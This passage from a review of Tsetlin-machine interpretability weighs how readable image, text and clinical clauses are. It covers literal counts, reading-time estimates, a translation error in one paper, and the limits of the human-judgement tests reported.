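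For a single photograph, the paper's method recreates parts of the face in colour, while a gradient-based method applied to ResNet50 produces only a heatmap of important regions. The class pictures for "Smiling" and "High Cheekbones" are similar because the two attributes share most of their patterns, and the picture for "Male" is the most distinctive. Such pictures could show a builder that two labels are entangled. But an average photograph for each attribute might show the same thing without a model, and the paper doesn't make that comparison.

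These pictures are saliency maps rather than rules, so they show only how much each pixel matters. Each clause in the CelebA model covers 9 of 4,096 pixels, so no single clause describes a smile. The face appears only when the program overlays thousands of clauses, which loses the information about which conditions belong together. Unlike with most saliency maps, a program can list the clauses behind any coloured pixel, and a person still needs those clauses to predict the label of a new image.

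### How much there is to read

The CIFAR-10 machine that Helin and colleagues trained has 2,000 clauses for each of ten classes and a budget of 64 literals per clause. If every clause used its full budget, the machine would contain

2,000 × 10 × 64 = 1,280,000 literals

Reading them at one literal per second would take about 355 hours. The actual number of literals is probably lower. With the same budget on the two-class version of CIFAR-10, Abeyrathna and colleagues found an average of 34 literals per clause. At that average, there would be about 680,000 literals, which would take about 190 hours to read. The model being read misclassifies 35% of the test images.

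Explaining one decision takes less reading because only the matching clauses vote, but it can still be complicated. In an example from Helin and colleagues, a photograph of a ship matched negative clauses for every class, including "ship" itself. The class sums for "ship" and "automobile" were both above the target T. To explain why the machine chose "ship", a person would have to compare two large sets of votes, each including votes for and against the class.

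The class sums can indicate how certain a classification is, even if no one reads the clauses. Helin and colleagues convert each sum into a score between 0 and 1, then divide the highest score by the total for all ten classes. The ship's result was 0.389, which reflects how close the competing class sums were. Of the 10,000 test images, 1,231 had a result of at least 0.6, and the machine classified 93.2% of those correctly. A builder can use this result to refer uncertain images to a person, but it doesn't explain what the machine responded to.

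### What makes a clause hard to read

In the example patch for 0, about four out of five pixel literals are negated, so readers have to picture which pixels are blank. This is harder with a negative clause, because one that contains NOT p can vote against a class only when pixel p is blank. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026) pretrains a version for text without negated literals. Removing them would work poorly for images, because adding ink could never stop a clause from matching, and an entirely dark image would match every clause.

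Thermometer bits add redundant conditions. A clause might require a pixel's red value to be above 0.25, above 0.5 and not above 0.75. The second condition implies the first, so a program can shorten all three to "red between 0.5 and 0.75". Blakely and Granmo use the same principle to report value ranges. (Their formula, as printed, gives the two ends of a clause's range in reverse order.)

Even after this step, a colour condition can be hard to picture. A pixel with red between 0.5 and 0.75, green below 0.25 and any amount of blue can be anything from brownish red to violet. A 3 by 3 pixel patch can contain nine such conditions, and they often don't match any colour or texture with a name.

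Composites are even harder to summarise because their machines use different input encodings. For example, there is no obvious way to show a literal about the direction of an edge in a picture made of colour literals. Shende and colleagues list composites as future work for their method.

### Shorter, shared and nested clauses

A literal budget makes clauses much shorter. On MNIST, Abeyrathna and colleagues reduced the average convolutional clause from 40.3 literals to 7.1 with a budget of eight literals, and accuracy fell only from 99.28% to 99.22%. They also varied the number of clauses in machines without convolution. Each accuracy below is the highest reached in the weakest of five runs.

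| Clauses | Budget | Accuracy | Literals per clause | Total literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 | 95.96% | 2.1 | 525 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 97.67% | 2.6 | 2,600 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 98.40% | 5.8 | 46,400 |
| 8,000 | none | 98.32% | 47.7 | 381,600 |

The paper is inconsistent about whether the clause counts are for the whole machine or for each class. If they are for each class, the actual totals are ten times those in the last column. A person reading one literal per second could still read the smallest machine in about an hour and a half.

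But a clause with two literals doesn't show a recognisable shape. The long clause for 0 shows part of a stroke because it includes more than 60 pixels, whereas "this pixel is dark and that one is blank" could be true of many digits. Shortening the clauses makes the machine quicker to read, but each clause then explains less on its own, and more depends on how the clauses vote together. The same is true of single-layer gate networks.

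Sharing clauses between classes also shortens the list of rules. Shende and colleagues' model uses 2,500 clauses for all ten digits, but each clause has ten weights.

Nested clauses could reduce the number of rules further. Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues say that their graph Tsetlin machine needs exponentially fewer clauses, which makes it more interpretable. To read a nested clause, a person has to replace every message with the condition that triggered it, layer by layer.

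It is easy to make a mistake when translating a clause into a readable rule, as the paper's own worked example shows. The example uses a machine with only four clauses that recognises five-letter sequences containing three As in a row. One clause requires an A with an A to its left, and requires that the node to the right has not sent the message "not A", so any letter there must be an A. The paper's step-by-step translation loses a NOT and turns the last condition into "the letter to the right is not A". It therefore reports a match at the third A of BAAAE instead of the middle one. The final label is the same, but the translated rule describes two As followed by another letter, which also occurs in sequences without three As in a row.

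### Tests with human readers

Abeyrathna and colleagues report what seems to be the only measurement of whether people can recognise image clauses. They trained a Tsetlin machine to group MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1 without labels. Each run produced about 35 groups, each with one clause that votes for it and one that votes against it. The table shows the share of clauses that a human judged recognisable, with the standard deviation over five runs.

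| Literal budget | Supporting clauses | Opposing clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 84.9% ± 5.2 | 32.2% ± 6.3 |
| 800 | 85.5% ± 7.8 | 33.0% ± 7.2 |
| 1,200 | 88.8% ± 2.7 | 39.1% ± 8.0 |
| 1,568 (no limit) | 86.5% ± 1.3 | 33.6% ± 7.6 |

Most supporting clauses resembled something recognizable, but about two thirds of the opposing ones didn't. This is a serious problem for people inspecting the machine, because half of its clauses are opposing ones. Abeyrathna and colleagues conclude that limiting clause length improved interpretability. The evidence for that is weak, since only the budget of 1,200 clearly scored higher than no limit, and the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

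The test is also easy, because it covers only the two digits that are simplest to tell apart. The paper doesn't report how many people judged the clauses or what they counted as recognisable. Nobody had to predict which new images a clause would match or what label the machine would give. A clause can resemble a 0 and still fail to match most zeros because it requires one particular pixel to be blank.

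Other papers infer interpretability from the form of the rules alone. Granmo and colleagues call their patches easier for humans to interpret than a neural network, but they didn't test this. Sharma and colleagues argue that people are good at understanding short, flat AND-rules and cite psychological research from 1991. That may well be true of short rules, but it doesn't show that people can understand thousands of long rules about pixels. CAIR's *Tsetlin Machine*, a web page by the research centre at the University of Agder where much of this work originated, also states that the machine's reasoning is easy to understand, but reports no test. Shende and colleagues compared their pictures with a heatmap but didn't ask people to use either.

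### Where reading clauses works

Clauses are easiest to read when they are short and the data has few features, all with names. *AI-Based Clinical Rule Discovery for NMIBC Recurrence through Tsetlin Machines* (2025) predicts whether bladder cancer will return, using the records of 330 patients. One rule for high risk is "hospital stay longer than 3 days AND more than 3 tumours". A doctor can understand this immediately, compare it with medical knowledge and discuss it with the patient. The machine reached an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for a model made of decision trees and 0.42 for the risk tables that doctors use. A readable rule can still mislead. A long hospital stay may be a sign of a difficult case, so shortening it wouldn't necessarily lower the risk.

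Text has similar advantages because each literal is a word. On a collection of sports articles, Abeyrathna and colleagues cut the average clause from 44 literals to fewer than three with a budget of 32, and accuracy rose from 94.1% to 98.2%. The short clauses for football contained related words, while the long ones relied heavily on the absence of words.

Rules about images can be equally readable if their inputs are named measurements instead of pixels. The 30 features in the breast cancer dataset describe properties of cells in microscope images, such as perimeter and texture. The library by Thambawita and colleagues can print conditions on these features, such as "worst perimeter at least 105.9", and its machines classified about 97% of the test cases correctly. This approach only works if someone knows in advance which measurements matter and can reliably extract them from the image.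 That is possible for cells under a microscope, but nobody has a comparable list of measurements for telling cats from dogs in a photograph.
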